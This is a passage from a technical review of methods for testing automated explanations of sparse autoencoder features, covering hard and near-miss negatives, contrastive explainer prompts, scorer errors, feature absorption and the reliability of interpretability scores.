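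The finding that none of the 248 features passed would be more convincing if the test had included features that ought to pass. Ma and colleagues report no such control, and a search with 50 attempts of each kind is hard to pass. A feature that was wrong on only 10% of the texts of each kind would still produce three counterexamples of each kind about 79% of the time. But the searches were much shorter. In the 153 cases for which Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds, 75% finished within two. With a 10% error rate, that would happen only about 0.5% of the time, so most of these features must fail on a large share of such texts.

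Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why SAEs might favour cues such as "wait". In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text is the sum of a fixed cue of size $a$ and a variable part of size $b$, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. A sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the cue only from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$. The expected squared size of what remains of the variable part is at most

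$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps 0.9 of its size. The bound for the variable part is 0.48 if it is spread over 100 directions and 0.00007 if it is spread over 1,600. A penalty that hardly affects the cue can thus remove nearly everything else about the reasoning. This models one decoding step with a given dictionary, not how an SAE trains. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments and limit their conclusion to single features found by this kind of comparison. A model could still represent reasoning across many features.

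### Written and retrieved negatives

Retrieval can only return texts that exist. A corpus sample may contain just three near-misses for a rare word, and it is unlikely to contain two versions of the banana problem that differ only in style. A language model can write as many near-misses or style variants as the tester wants.

But text written for a test has peculiarities of its own. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from the labels of 500 Gemma features. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that express each label, and the benchmark tests how well different methods separate them from texts that don't. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to Gemma's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914, while the labelled SAE features reached 0.695. Wu and colleagues attribute the word counter's success to statistical biases in model-written text. GPT-4o mini wrote the positives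 and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a classifier can separate the two just by recognising which model wrote each text.

The benchmark also has hard negatives. GPT-4o mini wrote these too, so authorship doesn't distinguish them from the positive texts. To make them, the model lists phrases related to the label, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes a text that uses one of them in an unrelated sense. For a label about bridges, it might write about a pupil's suspension from school. Wu and colleagues don't report a separate score on these texts, so we don't know how much harder they are.

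*AxBench* treats the label as the truth and measures how well each method detects it, whereas a test of explanations treats the feature's activation as the truth. If the feature activates on the text about school in such a test, the text is evidence that the label is wrong or incomplete, rather than a failed negative. The *AxBench* results suggest that many labels have this problem. When Wu and colleagues used training data to choose the best feature for each label, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so another feature often matched the written texts better than the one that carried the label.

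In many evaluations, a model writes the test texts but isn't asked for near-misses. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five activating and five neutral sentences for each description. The prompts in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) and *SAEExplainer* (2026) ask for low-activation sentences that are "completely unrelated" to the explanation. Such negatives are no harder than random text. The activating sentences can still expose an explanation that is too broad, as in the "belt" example, but both prompts also tell the model to choose sentences it is confident will activate the feature. This steers it towards typical cases and away from borderline ones, where errors in the explanation are most likely. Puri and colleagues take their negatives from a corpus instead. They argue that asking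 a model to avoid a concept, like asking someone not to think of a pink elephant, introduces unnatural biases.

EleutherAI had a similar worry in 2024. It considered having a model write counterexamples but called this hard, because models "aren't great" at consistently writing negations or texts that almost contain a concept. It gave no measurements. The procedure in *AxBench* is consistent with this, since GPT-4o mini had to go through related phrases and their other meanings before writing the examples, and the number of valid hard negatives still varied between concepts.

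Ma and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that this remark is out of date for strong models, at least when they can see a feature's activations before they write. In 31% of the searches with a reported length, Gemini 3 Pro needed only one round, so at least three of its first five false positives and at least three of its first five false negatives were valid. These texts have either the style of reasoning or actual reasoning, but not both, which makes them near-misses in EleutherAI's sense. Ma and colleagues didn't test whether strong models do as well when they see only the explanation.

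## Showing near-misses to the model that writes the explanation

The counterexamples discussed so far can't improve an explanation because they are used only after the explainer has written it. Showing the explainer a few near-misses first might prevent some of the mistakes that the tests expose. The standard prompt contains no near-misses. Paulo and colleagues give their explainer 40 positives, and if all 40 contain "don't stop", the explanation "the word 'stop'" fits them as well as "'stop' after a negated verb".

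More positive examples wouldn't help the explainer choose between the two explanations, because positives can only rule out explanations that are too narrow. The explanation "any text at all" fits every possible set of positives. Explainers don't write that, presumably because they have learned what ordinary English looks like and look for whatever is unusual about the examples. In effect, they compare the examples with random text from memory, but this comparison can't reveal that the feature is off on "bus stop".

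The choice of positives affects which mistakes the explainer makes. As with Paulo and colleagues' "buffer" and food features, the strongest activations can make an explanation too narrow, and a sample from the whole range can make it too vague. This is probably because the strongest contexts often share a topic, a phrase and a grammatical pattern, and an explanation that mentions all three excludes most other text. Weaker positives share less, so the explainer describes only what they still have in common. Sampling more widely therefore tends to increase recall and reduce specificity, and without negatives the explainer has no examples showing that its explanation is too broad.

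The model that writes the explanation also can't tell whether it would fit other features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) estimates that ignoring explanations that several features share inflates reported interpretability by about a third of the bits needed to identify a feature. Identifying one feature in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits, so an explanation that falls short by a third of that would leave about 25 candidates.

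### Five negatives in the prompt

Delphi's `ContrastiveExplainer`, which runs automatically with FAISS negatives, puts positives and negatives into a single prompt. EleutherAI intends this to make the explainer less likely to describe properties that also appear in non-activating contexts. The documented configuration allows up to 15 positives and 5 negatives and sets a threshold of 0.3. The documentation doesn't define the threshold, but it is probably the share of the maximum activation above which Delphi highlights a token.

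Here is an invented prompt of this kind for the "was sold" feature, much shorter than a real one:

> The feature activates on the word between « and » in these contexts:
>
> 1. The farmhouse was «sold» to a young couple in May.
> 2. Both flats had been «sold» before the auction.
> 3. The corner plot was «sold» for less than the asking price.
>
> It does not activate in these similar contexts:
>
> 4. A young couple sold the farmhouse in May.
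> 5. The farmhouse has been on the market since May.
>
> Describe what the first group has in common and the second group lacks.

An explainer given only the first three sentences might write "the word 'sold' in news about house sales". Given all five, it might write "the word 'sold' after a form of 'be', in news about house sales". The added condition comes from sentence 4, since the first explanation already excluded sentence 5, which doesn't contain "sold".

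The second explanation is still wrong, because the feature also activates on "The painting was sold in Paris". Negatives can't correct this error, because only a positive example from outside property news would show the explainer that the topic doesn't matter. A contrastive prompt therefore still needs varied positives.

Five negatives are also few. If a share $q$ of the pool contradicts a wrong explanation, the chance that at least one of five negatives drawn from it does so is

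$$1 - (1-q)^5.$$

In the earlier illustration, five of the fifty nearest contexts contained "sold" in the active voice, so $q = 0.10$ and the explainer would see such a sentence only 41% of the time. With random negatives and the earlier figure of 0.45% for "stop", the chance is 2%. If the tester searches for contexts that share the activating token, every negative contradicts the explanation "the word 'sold'", so the explainer needs to see only one.

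EleutherAI's documentation doesn't report whether the `ContrastiveExplainer` produces better explanations, and no published comparison seems to isolate its effect. Comparing it with Paulo and colleagues' setup wouldn't isolate the effect of adding negatives, because the number of positives would also fall from 40 to 15. A fair trial would give both explainers the same 15 positives, then add five negatives for one and five more positives for the other. Prompt length is no obstacle, since each prompt would contain 20 contexts rather than 40.

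### Evidence from images and patients

The best measurement of contrast comes from image models. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. It used four collections of photographs: two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet, which covers many kinds of everyday objects. For each combination of collection and encoder, it tested 1,000 features with five pairs of test images per feature. The two images in a pair had very similar embeddings, but one activated the feature strongly and the other weakly or not at all. GPT-5.6-Terra had to identify which image activated the feature more, so guessing would score 50%.

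In one condition, the model saw the top images for the feature, with the activating regions highlighted. In another, it also saw bottom images, on which the feature had low activation. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Collection and encoder | Top images | Top and bottom images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3 | 73.0 | 6.7 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 67.9 | 6.9 |
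| CUB (birds), DINOv3 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 6.0 |
| CUB (birds), SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 6.6 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4 | 73.2 | 5.8 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 1.7 |

Bottom images helped in all eight cases, by an average of 6 points on birds and cars and 2 on ImageNet. Gu and colleagues chose them for low activation, not for resemblance to the top images. But in a collection of bird photographs, the bottom images also show birds, so they are near-misses anyway. On ImageNet, the top images might show birds and the bottom ones trucks. The smaller gain there would make sense if contrast helps mainly when the negatives resemble the positives. The gain could also be smaller simply because ImageNet's broad categories make the task easier from the start.

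Adding bottom images also increases the number of images the model sees, and no condition added more top images instead. Another condition serves as a partial control. In it, Gu and colleagues added edited versions of the top images, with the feature turned down and turned up. This raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 points, so the number of images probably doesn't explain most of the gain from bottom images.

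In these comparisons, the example images serve as the explanation. A text explanation has to summarize the examples in a few words, which could lose some of the benefit. Gu and colleagues tested this on 200 NABirds features by having GPT-5.6-Terra write a one-sentence description and then judge the test pairs from that sentence alone. Descriptions based on top images scored 62.9%, and those based on top and bottom images scored 67.3%. For the same features, the images themselves scored 63.4% and 69.4%, so about three quarters of the gain remained when text replaced the images. With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the 4.4-point gain from text is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

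The improvement did not show up on less demanding measures. The CLIP score, which rates how well a text matches an image, was 0.204 for descriptions from top images and 0.202 for those from top and bottom images. The benefit appeared when the test used closely matched pairs. The same may well be true for text, because if contrast mainly makes explanations more specific, a test with random negatives will hardly detect the improvement.

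Negatives found in a collection differ from the positives in several ways at once. For one bird feature, the top and bottom images suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose, its prominence or the bird being in flight. Turning the feature up in an edited image made the tail whiter, which singled out the colour. Adding edited images didn't improve the explainer's written descriptions when it already had bottom images (67.1% against 67.3%), but it did help when the model judged from the images directly. Gu and colleagues suggest that a single short sentence can't hold much more information.

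Random negatives can be useful when the explainer doesn't know what is ordinary. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, trained SAEs on embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. To explain a feature, they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the records of 20 patients who activated it strongly and 20 random patients who didn't. They asked for a description that would fit most of the first group but not many of the second, and warned against findings like "no evidence of bowel obstruction", which are too common to be useful. A language model may not know which findings are common among people who have had an abdominal scan, and the records of 20 random patients will show it.

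Randomly chosen negatives are less useful for telling one liver disease from another. Suppose a feature responds to cirrhosis and 3% of patients have some other chronic liver disease. There is a 54% chance that 20 randomly chosen patients include none with those other diseases, and then nothing in the prompt contradicts the explanation "chronic liver disease".

Holland and colleagues tested each explanation on 20 new patients who activated the feature and 20 who didn't, and counted the feature as interpretable if the model classified at least 75% correctly. By this standard, 88.6% of the features from radiology reports were interpretable, compared with 52.5% of those from images. Contrast may have contributed to these rates, but we can't tell how much because all the explanations came from the contrastive prompt. The test was also lenient, because the negatives were again random and the prompt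 told the model that exactly half the patients belonged to the group. Holland and colleagues suggest comparisons with neighbouring features and clinically similar patients as future work.

### Explainers that test and revise

An explainer can draft an explanation, look for cases that contradict it and revise, instead of receiving negatives at the start. In a 2025 paper on falsifying explanations, Ma and colleagues combine a tree-based, iterative explainer with a structured format that divides an explanation into components. They report that both improve explanation quality.

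The format makes sense for features with several meanings. For the feature that activates on both "buffer" and "Buffy", one component could describe things that separate or protect, and another could describe the television character. If a context about a buffering video is a false positive, the explainer can narrow the first component and leave the second alone. With a single sentence covering both meanings, the same correction could easily lower recall on "Buffy". A tree also lets an explainer pursue several revisions of a draft, so one bad revision needn't spoil the result. Neither the components nor the tree requires near-misses in the prompt, so the reported improvement isn't in itself evidence for contrastive prompting.

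Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent more freedom. They began by judging Delphi's explanations of 50 features from a Gemma 2 2B SAE by hand, and found 19 of them, or 38%, faulty:

| Fault | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input, though the feature is better explained by its effect on the model's output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

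Near-misses are most relevant to the seven cases in the first row, except those that were too narrow. Parkhamchuk and Payne blame faults of this kind on pipelines that rely on the strongest activations and don't explore negatives, weaker activations or adversarial inputs.

Their agent, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, could retrieve contexts from different activation levels and similar contexts where the feature was off. It could also write its own tests, including matched pairs that differ only in the element being tested and edge cases meant to disprove its current explanation. When one feature seemed to detect the word "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The feature stayed off, and the agent concluded that the feature responds to recorded evidence.

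On 27 features, the agent's explanations scored about as well as Delphi's but no better:

| | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Each had the best explanation for 13 features, and a human expert had the best one for the remaining feature. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times Paulo and colleagues' estimate for a standard explanation.

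Whether this counts against contrast depends on the negatives in the test, which Parkhamchuk and Payne's overview of the project doesn't specify. They observe that when the agent was wrong, its explanations were too specific, whereas Delphi's tended towards "vaguely-correct broadness". With random negatives, an explanation would lose points for being too specific but few for being too broad, so an agent that had learned exactly where a feature stops activating would gain almost nothing from that knowledge. Scoring the same 27 pairs of explanations on near-misses would be an easy way to find out.

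Parkhamchuk and Payne favour a different interpretation, that the SAE's features limit the score because many have no clean one-sentence explanation. The agent itself also lost early findings during long runs, and it sometimes replaced a correct explanation with a worse one.

An explainer can also learn from activations during training. *SAEExplainer* describes one trained this way and presents two cases. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that label didn't activate the feature. The trained explainer narrowed the label to the Dart programming language and named specific objects such as `package:flutter`, and texts written from its explanation activated the feature strongly. For the other feature, it replaced "third-person singular verbs" with the word "Hates" in film titles. These are chosen examples, and they test only whether texts that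 fit the explanation activate the feature. Texts written from an explanation that is too narrow would activate it too, so strong activation doesn't show that the first feature is limited to Dart.

### Keeping the test separate from the prompt

Once an explainer has seen negatives, the test must not reuse them. The direct effect of reuse is easy to calculate. If $m$ of the $n$ test negatives were in the prompt, and the explanation excludes all of those but has a false-positive rate of $F$ on the rest, balanced accuracy rises by

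$$\frac{F\,m}{2n}.$$

With five of fifty negatives reused and $F = 0.4$, the increase is 0.02, which is small but about the size of the gap between the agent and Delphi. Delphi's sampler splits contexts into a training set for writing explanations and a testing set for scoring them. However, the example code in EleutherAI's documentation passes a feature's whole list of non-activating contexts to the scorer. It is unclear from the documentation whether the explainer's five come from the same list, so anyone using the `ContrastiveExplainer` would need to check.

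Removing the reused contexts isn't enough if the prompt and the test get their negatives from the same kind of search. An explanation can then score well by excluding what the search usually returns, even if it misses what the feature responds to. Suppose 45 of the 50 property articles nearest to the "was sold" positives are about houses still on the market, and in the other five, somebody "sold" a house. The explanation "news about house sales" covers all fifty, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50. After seeing a few of the 45, an explainer might write "news about completed house sales, not houses still on the market". This would score about 0.95 on fifty new negatives from the same search. It would score only 0.50 on fifty sentences like "A young couple sold the farmhouse", which all describe completed sales.

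Explanations that list exclusions are a likely sign of this. For example, "The word 'sold', but not in the active voice and not in sports reports" may rule out every negative in the prompt. The first exclusion follows the feature's actual rule, but the second comes from a single sentence about a captain who "sold his teammates short", and it wrongly rules out "The striker was sold to Milan". Recall won't reveal the mistake if all the test positives come from property news. Gu and colleagues prompt for one concise, standalone sentence that doesn't mention the examples, which discourages such lists.

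Repeated scoring is another way to fit an explanation to the test. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could score its own drafts, and for one feature it made 45 rephrasings in a row to gain 2%, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both Delphi and the agent. Some of the advantage from keeping the highest score can be luck. If 45 equally good explanations each have a true balanced accuracy of 0.80, and each is scored on its own 100 positives and 100 negatives, the best will score about 0.86 on average. Scoring them all on the same contexts makes the differences smaller, but the top scorer may still be the one that happens to suit those contexts.

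A test that avoids these problems needs data that the explainer has never used:

1. Divide the corpus by document before searching for negatives, and remove near-copies that appear in more than one part.
2. Take the explainer's positives and negatives from the first part, and use the second for any scores that guide revisions.
3. Score the final explanations once, on the third part, with some negatives found by a different method from those in the prompt.
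4. Use the same test contexts for the contrastive and the ordinary explainer, and report recall separately, since contrast can make an explanation too narrow.

Gu and colleagues came close to this by building explanations from training images and testing them on held-out ones. They chose the bottom images by low activation but the test pairs by similarity. Holland and colleagues separated the data even more strictly, testing on patients held out from every stage of discovery and on patients from other hospitals. But they used random negatives in both the prompts and the tests, so an explanation that confuses two similar diseases could pass the tests at every hospital.

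## What a failed hard-negative test shows

An explanation fails a hard-negative test when the scorer predicts that the feature is active in many contexts where it is off. The explanation may be too broad, but the contexts may also be doubtful negatives, the scorer may have misapplied the explanation, or the feature may have an arbitrary boundary that no sensible description would match.

Low scores have mixed causes in other tests too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) analyzes 100 low-scoring explanations that a fine-tuned model wrote and another model judged against reference labels. The explainer was wrong in only 27% of cases. In 43.5% the reference label was poor, in 18% the feature activated too rarely to be easy to describe, and in 11% the judge was wrong. A hard-negative test doesn't use reference labels, so these percentages don't apply to it. Still,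 it makes sense to rule out bad negatives and scorer errors before rewriting an explanation.

### Doubtful negatives

Some contexts labelled as negatives actually activate the feature, as in EleutherAI's neighbour test, and a filter on the saved activations removes them. The filter does not remove borderline cases, because many SAEs set a feature to zero unless its value passes a threshold. If the threshold is 4.0, a context at 4.1 is a positive, while a context at 3.9 has a recorded activation of zero, just like one at −20. A search for near-misses is much more likely to return the context at 3.9 than the one at −20.

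A reader probably can't tell a context with an activation of 3.9 from one with an activation of 4.1. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test in which a language model tries to find an intruder among contexts that activate a feature. When the intruder came from a nearby tenth of the feature's activation distribution, accuracy was close to chance. Accuracy rose for more distant tenths but stayed below that for non-activating intruders. This evidence is indirect because all the contexts from the activation distribution were positives, but a small difference in activation is unlikely to become visible in the text just because it crosses the threshold.

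To check for this, a tester can save each feature's value before the threshold and score the borderline negatives separately. If most of the false positives are borderline, the explanation may be fine.

The text that determines whether a feature activates can also lie outside the excerpt shown to the scorer. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations on batches of 256 tokens but showed the scorer only 32 of them at a time. Suppose a feature activates on "the court" only in articles about tennis. "She walked back onto the court" could then be a positive in one article and a negative in another. If the word "tennis" came 100 tokens earlier, the scorer cannot distinguish the two.

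Short windows affect many features. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut activating examples down to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, then ran the model on these snippets. They kept a feature only if at least 90% of its snippets still activated it, which excluded 51% of the features they evaluated in SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in SAEs with a million. The problem should be smaller with Paulo and colleagues' longer windows, but it probably also grows with the size of the SAE.

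A tester can check whether a label depends on text the scorer couldn't see by running the model on the window alone. If a negative now activates the feature, or a positive no longer does, the label depended on text outside the window. The tester can then lengthen the window or label the examples without the surrounding text.

### Scorer errors

The detection prompt that Paulo and colleagues give their scorer contains a worked example that is hard to follow consistently. The explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." It could cover every position or only tight ends:

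| Context | If any position counts | If only tight ends count | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | yes | yes | yes |
| Names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | no | no | no |
| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington | yes | no | no |
| Videos that aren't eligible for ads | no | no | no |
| Tackle Byron Bell and guard Amini | yes | no | yes |

Neither reading gives the answers in the prompt, which accept a tackle and reject a defensive end. The worked example for fuzzing uses the same explanation but accepts a marked "end" after "Defensive". The answers may accurately record where a real feature activated, but the scorer gets only the explanation, which gives no reason to treat a tackle and a defensive end differently.

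With random negatives this hardly matters, because either reading rejects the months and the ads, but most hard negatives are like the defensive end. The prompt also includes an instruction for the scorer to answer 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", although detection doesn't mark any tokens. That instruction seems to come from the fuzzing prompt, and van der Ben and colleagues use the same wording in their detection prompt.

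Scorers can also give inconsistent answers. For the feature that activates on the "is" in phrases like "This is needed because", Paulo and colleagues' scorer accepted the marked tokens in fuzzing but rejected the same sentences in detection. Tian and colleagues found features that activated reliably on new texts resembling their positives but whose explanations scored 0.6 or less. Most of these features looked interpretable on inspection, and Tian and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the automated scoring. But a bad explanation of a good feature would produce the same pattern.

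A tester can measure scorer errors with explanations that a program can apply, such as "contains the word 'stop'". The scorer should agree with the program on every near-miss. For explanations about meaning, a person has to read a sample of the false positives. If that person decides a context doesn't fit the explanation, the scorer made the mistake.

### Broad explanations and arbitrary features

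If the negatives and the scorer pass these checks, the explanation covers text that the feature ignores. The explanation is too broad if a better description exists, but some features don't have one.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines features that track the first letter of a token. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had two features for the letter L, one for lower case and the other for upper case. This is ordinary feature splitting and needn't cause trouble. The explanation "tokens that start with L" would fail a hard-negative test for either feature, and adding "lower-case" or "upper-case" would fix it.

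Another of these SAEs had a feature that seemed to activate on tokens starting with S. It did not activate on "short", where a more specific feature for variants of that word activated instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific feature replaces the general one on some tokens.

Absorption happens because SAE training penalises activity. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, $d_S$ for "starts with S" and $d_{short}$ for the word itself. Suppose also that the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations and that every decoder direction has length 1. The SAE can reconstruct the sum perfectly in two ways:

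$$1\cdot d_S + 1\cdot d_{short} \quad\text{(penalty } 2\lambda), \qquad \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{d_S + d_{short}}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{(penalty } 1.41\lambda).$$

The second way uses one feature instead of two, which lowers the training loss, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present.

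In the real SAE, the "short" feature also supplied the information about the first letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly. Switching the feature off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

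*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Three interpretability researchers tried out DECODE, a visual tool for finding faulty features and explanations. One of them compared two features and found that the first activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". The second activated only on "state". Each feature's explanations were faithful when read alone, and the researcher noticed the odd boundary only by reading the two features' examples side by side.

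A hard-negative test could have found it too. Delisle and Tan's neighbour search would return contexts with "state" here. The explanation "words beginning with 'sta'" covers all of them, so it would score 0.50 if every negative came from that neighbour. "The word 'stop'" got the same score in the earlier example, but because it misses a real rule. The "sta" explanation gives the natural rule, to which the feature has an exception.

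"Words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'" would pass the test and is a reasonable label. With thirty exceptions, the label would be a list that wouldn't help anyone predict the thirty-first. To check for this, the tester can rewrite the explanation using half of the false positives and score it on the other half, with no word in both halves. If a short new condition excludes the second half without lowering recall, the original explanation was too broad. If only a list of exceptions works on the first half, and it fails on the second, the boundary is probably arbitrary. The tester can then look up which other features are active on the false positives to see whether a more specific feature has taken over.

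Arbitrary splits may be rare. The three researchers' final labels put 57, 18 and 42 of the SAE's 16,384 features in this category, less than 0.4% in each case. These are probably undercounts, since they caught only 23% to 44% of the cases in a reference set. By default, DECODE also skips features that have no neighbour with a decoder similarity of at least 0.40.

### Near-misses that a correct explanation accepts

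Tian and colleagues' method finds unreliable features without using explanations. For each feature, they collected 15 activating examples and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts with the same properties. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

They applied this to 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features whose explanations scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the texts written to resemble their positives. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

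In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating examples. Some of the failures may be due to missing context. Around 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the word that should have activated the feature, and failures were more common in texts with short openings.

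Texts like these would make very hard negatives, but a correct explanation might not exclude them. If a share $u$ of the hard negatives looks exactly like the positives, even a perfect scorer with the best possible explanation can't exceed

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{u}{2}.$$

The limit is 0.80 if 40% of the negatives are of this kind. Delisle and Tan's control explanations lost 30% to 39% of their margin over chance. By the same reasoning, they would have lost this much if that share of the hard negatives had been indistinguishable from positives and the rest had been no harder than random text. None of the drop would then be due to the explanations.

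Comparing two sets of generated texts can help separate the causes. One set is generated from the feature's positives, as in Tian and colleagues' method, and the other from the explanation alone. If the feature activates on most of the first set but little of the second, the explanation is probably too broad. If it often stays off on the first set as well, the problem is probably with the feature. In early trials, Tian and colleagues added machine-written descriptions to the prompt, and the resulting texts were less likely to activate the feature. They suspect some descriptions were too general.

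Larger SAEs have less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of lookalike texts that did not activate the feature roughly doubled. This is another reason, besides closer neighbours, that hard-negative scores could fall as SAEs grow even if the explanations were just as good.

### Reliability of small tests

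All these checks assume that a low score would stay low if someone repeated the test. Van der Ben and colleagues examined how much scores vary across repetitions, using two models and several SAE architectures. The table gives their results for detection. They call an intraclass correlation (ICC) below 0.5 poor. The last two columns exclude lasting differences between features and divide the remaining variance among its sources.

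| What changes | ICC, Pythia-160M | ICC, Apertus-8B | Share of variance, Pythia-160M | Share of variance, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 60% | 46% |
| Random draw of positives | 0.18 | 0.07 | 20% | 17% |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 11% | 9% |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 8% | 13% |
| SAE architecture | – | – | 1% | 15% |

Corpus and random draw together account for far more of the variance than architecture. For Apertus, the draw alone doesn't clearly account for more than architecture, since the intervals overlap. Another passage in the paper gives slightly different shares for Apertus, 50% for corpus and 11% for architecture. Some of the variation between corpora may be legitimate, because a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on code. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general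 collections of text.

In each draw, van der Ben and colleagues changed the explanation as well as the test. They picked ten of a feature's 100 strongest positives and had the explainer write a new explanation from them. The new explanations were usually similar to the old ones, so comparing their wording wouldn't have revealed the unstable scores.

Each test used ten random negatives, so these figures don't directly describe hard-negative scores. Simple sampling theory gives some idea of what to expect. If the scorer wrongly accepts a share $F$ of the negatives, and the test has $n$ of them, they add a standard error to balanced accuracy of

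$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is about 0.01 for "the word 'stop'" on ten random negatives, where $F$ is 0.0045. For an explanation that wrongly covers half of the near-misses, it is 0.08 with ten hard negatives and 0.035 with fifty. Retrieved negatives tend to resemble each other, which can raise the error further. If the fifty come from ten neighbouring features, five from each, and the scorer's errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much precision as about 17 independent negatives, and the standard error rises to 0.06.

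Noisier scores can still rank features reliably if the features' true scores differ enough. With a standard error of 0.06 and no other noise, the ICC would be about 0.86 if true scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across features, but about 0.4 if the standard deviation were 0.05. Hard negatives may well spread features' scores out more than random negatives do, so even with more noise they could rank features either more or less reliably.

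Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that would settle this. The tester repeats the evaluation several times, varying one factor between runs, and treats the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is below 0.5 or if the top features from different runs overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. For a hard-negative test, the set of near-misses should be one of the factors varied.

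### Comparing scores between features

Even a repeatable hard-negative score may not be comparable with another feature's score, because the test's difficulty depends on which contexts the search finds. The fifty nearest contexts are the closest 0.5% of a pool of 10,000, the size of van der Ben and colleagues' corpora, but the closest 0.016% of a 10-million-token sample divided into 32-token contexts. The difficulty also depends on the encoder. Some features have few near-misses in any pool. A feature that activates on "Tuesday" has many, such as sentences about Wednesday, but the nearest contexts for a feature that activates on a rare chemical's name may be ordinary chemistry.

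Testers can partly answer this objection by reporting random-negative and hard-negative scores side by side, and by using the same pool, encoder, filter and number of negatives for every feature. This makes averages over many features more comparable. It doesn't make the test equally hard for "Tuesday" and the rare chemical, so it is safer to compare explanations of the same feature on the same negatives. Marking the wrong tokens in a feature's own positives avoids the search for hard negatives, but tests only whether the explanation identifies the right token. Reweighting the results to estimate precision in the corpus gives all features a common scale, if the scorer is accurate enough.

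A random-explanation baseline, which applies another feature's explanation to the same contexts, is also worth including and should score about 0.5. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score from rules that ignore the explanation. He counts a score as evidence for an explanation only if it beats those rules and the score from a shuffled explanation doesn't, because a scorer can do well without explanations. In one of his experiments, a small scorer trained on Neuronpedia's stored snippets without explanations reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with explanations. But on the longer windows that he cut himself, shuffling the explanations reduced Jev's mean correlation with the true activations from 0.331 to 0.013.

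This baseline shows whether the scorer can find the answer from the contexts alone, but it is a poor measure of how hard the contexts are to tell apart. An explanation about cooking should score about 0.5 on the "Tuesday" feature whether the negatives are about Wednesday or about football. To measure difficulty, a tester could show the scorer several positives instead of an explanation, much as Gu and colleagues did with images, and treat the resulting score as a rough ceiling. An explanation that scores 0.65 where the examples score 0.70 has achieved 75% of the possible gain over chance, while one that scores 0.70 where the examples score 0.95 has achieved only 44%, despite its higher raw score.

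A neighbouring feature's explanation is a stricter baseline than a random one. If it scores as well as the feature's own explanation, the feature's own explanation doesn't distinguish the two features.

### How researchers used the scores in practice

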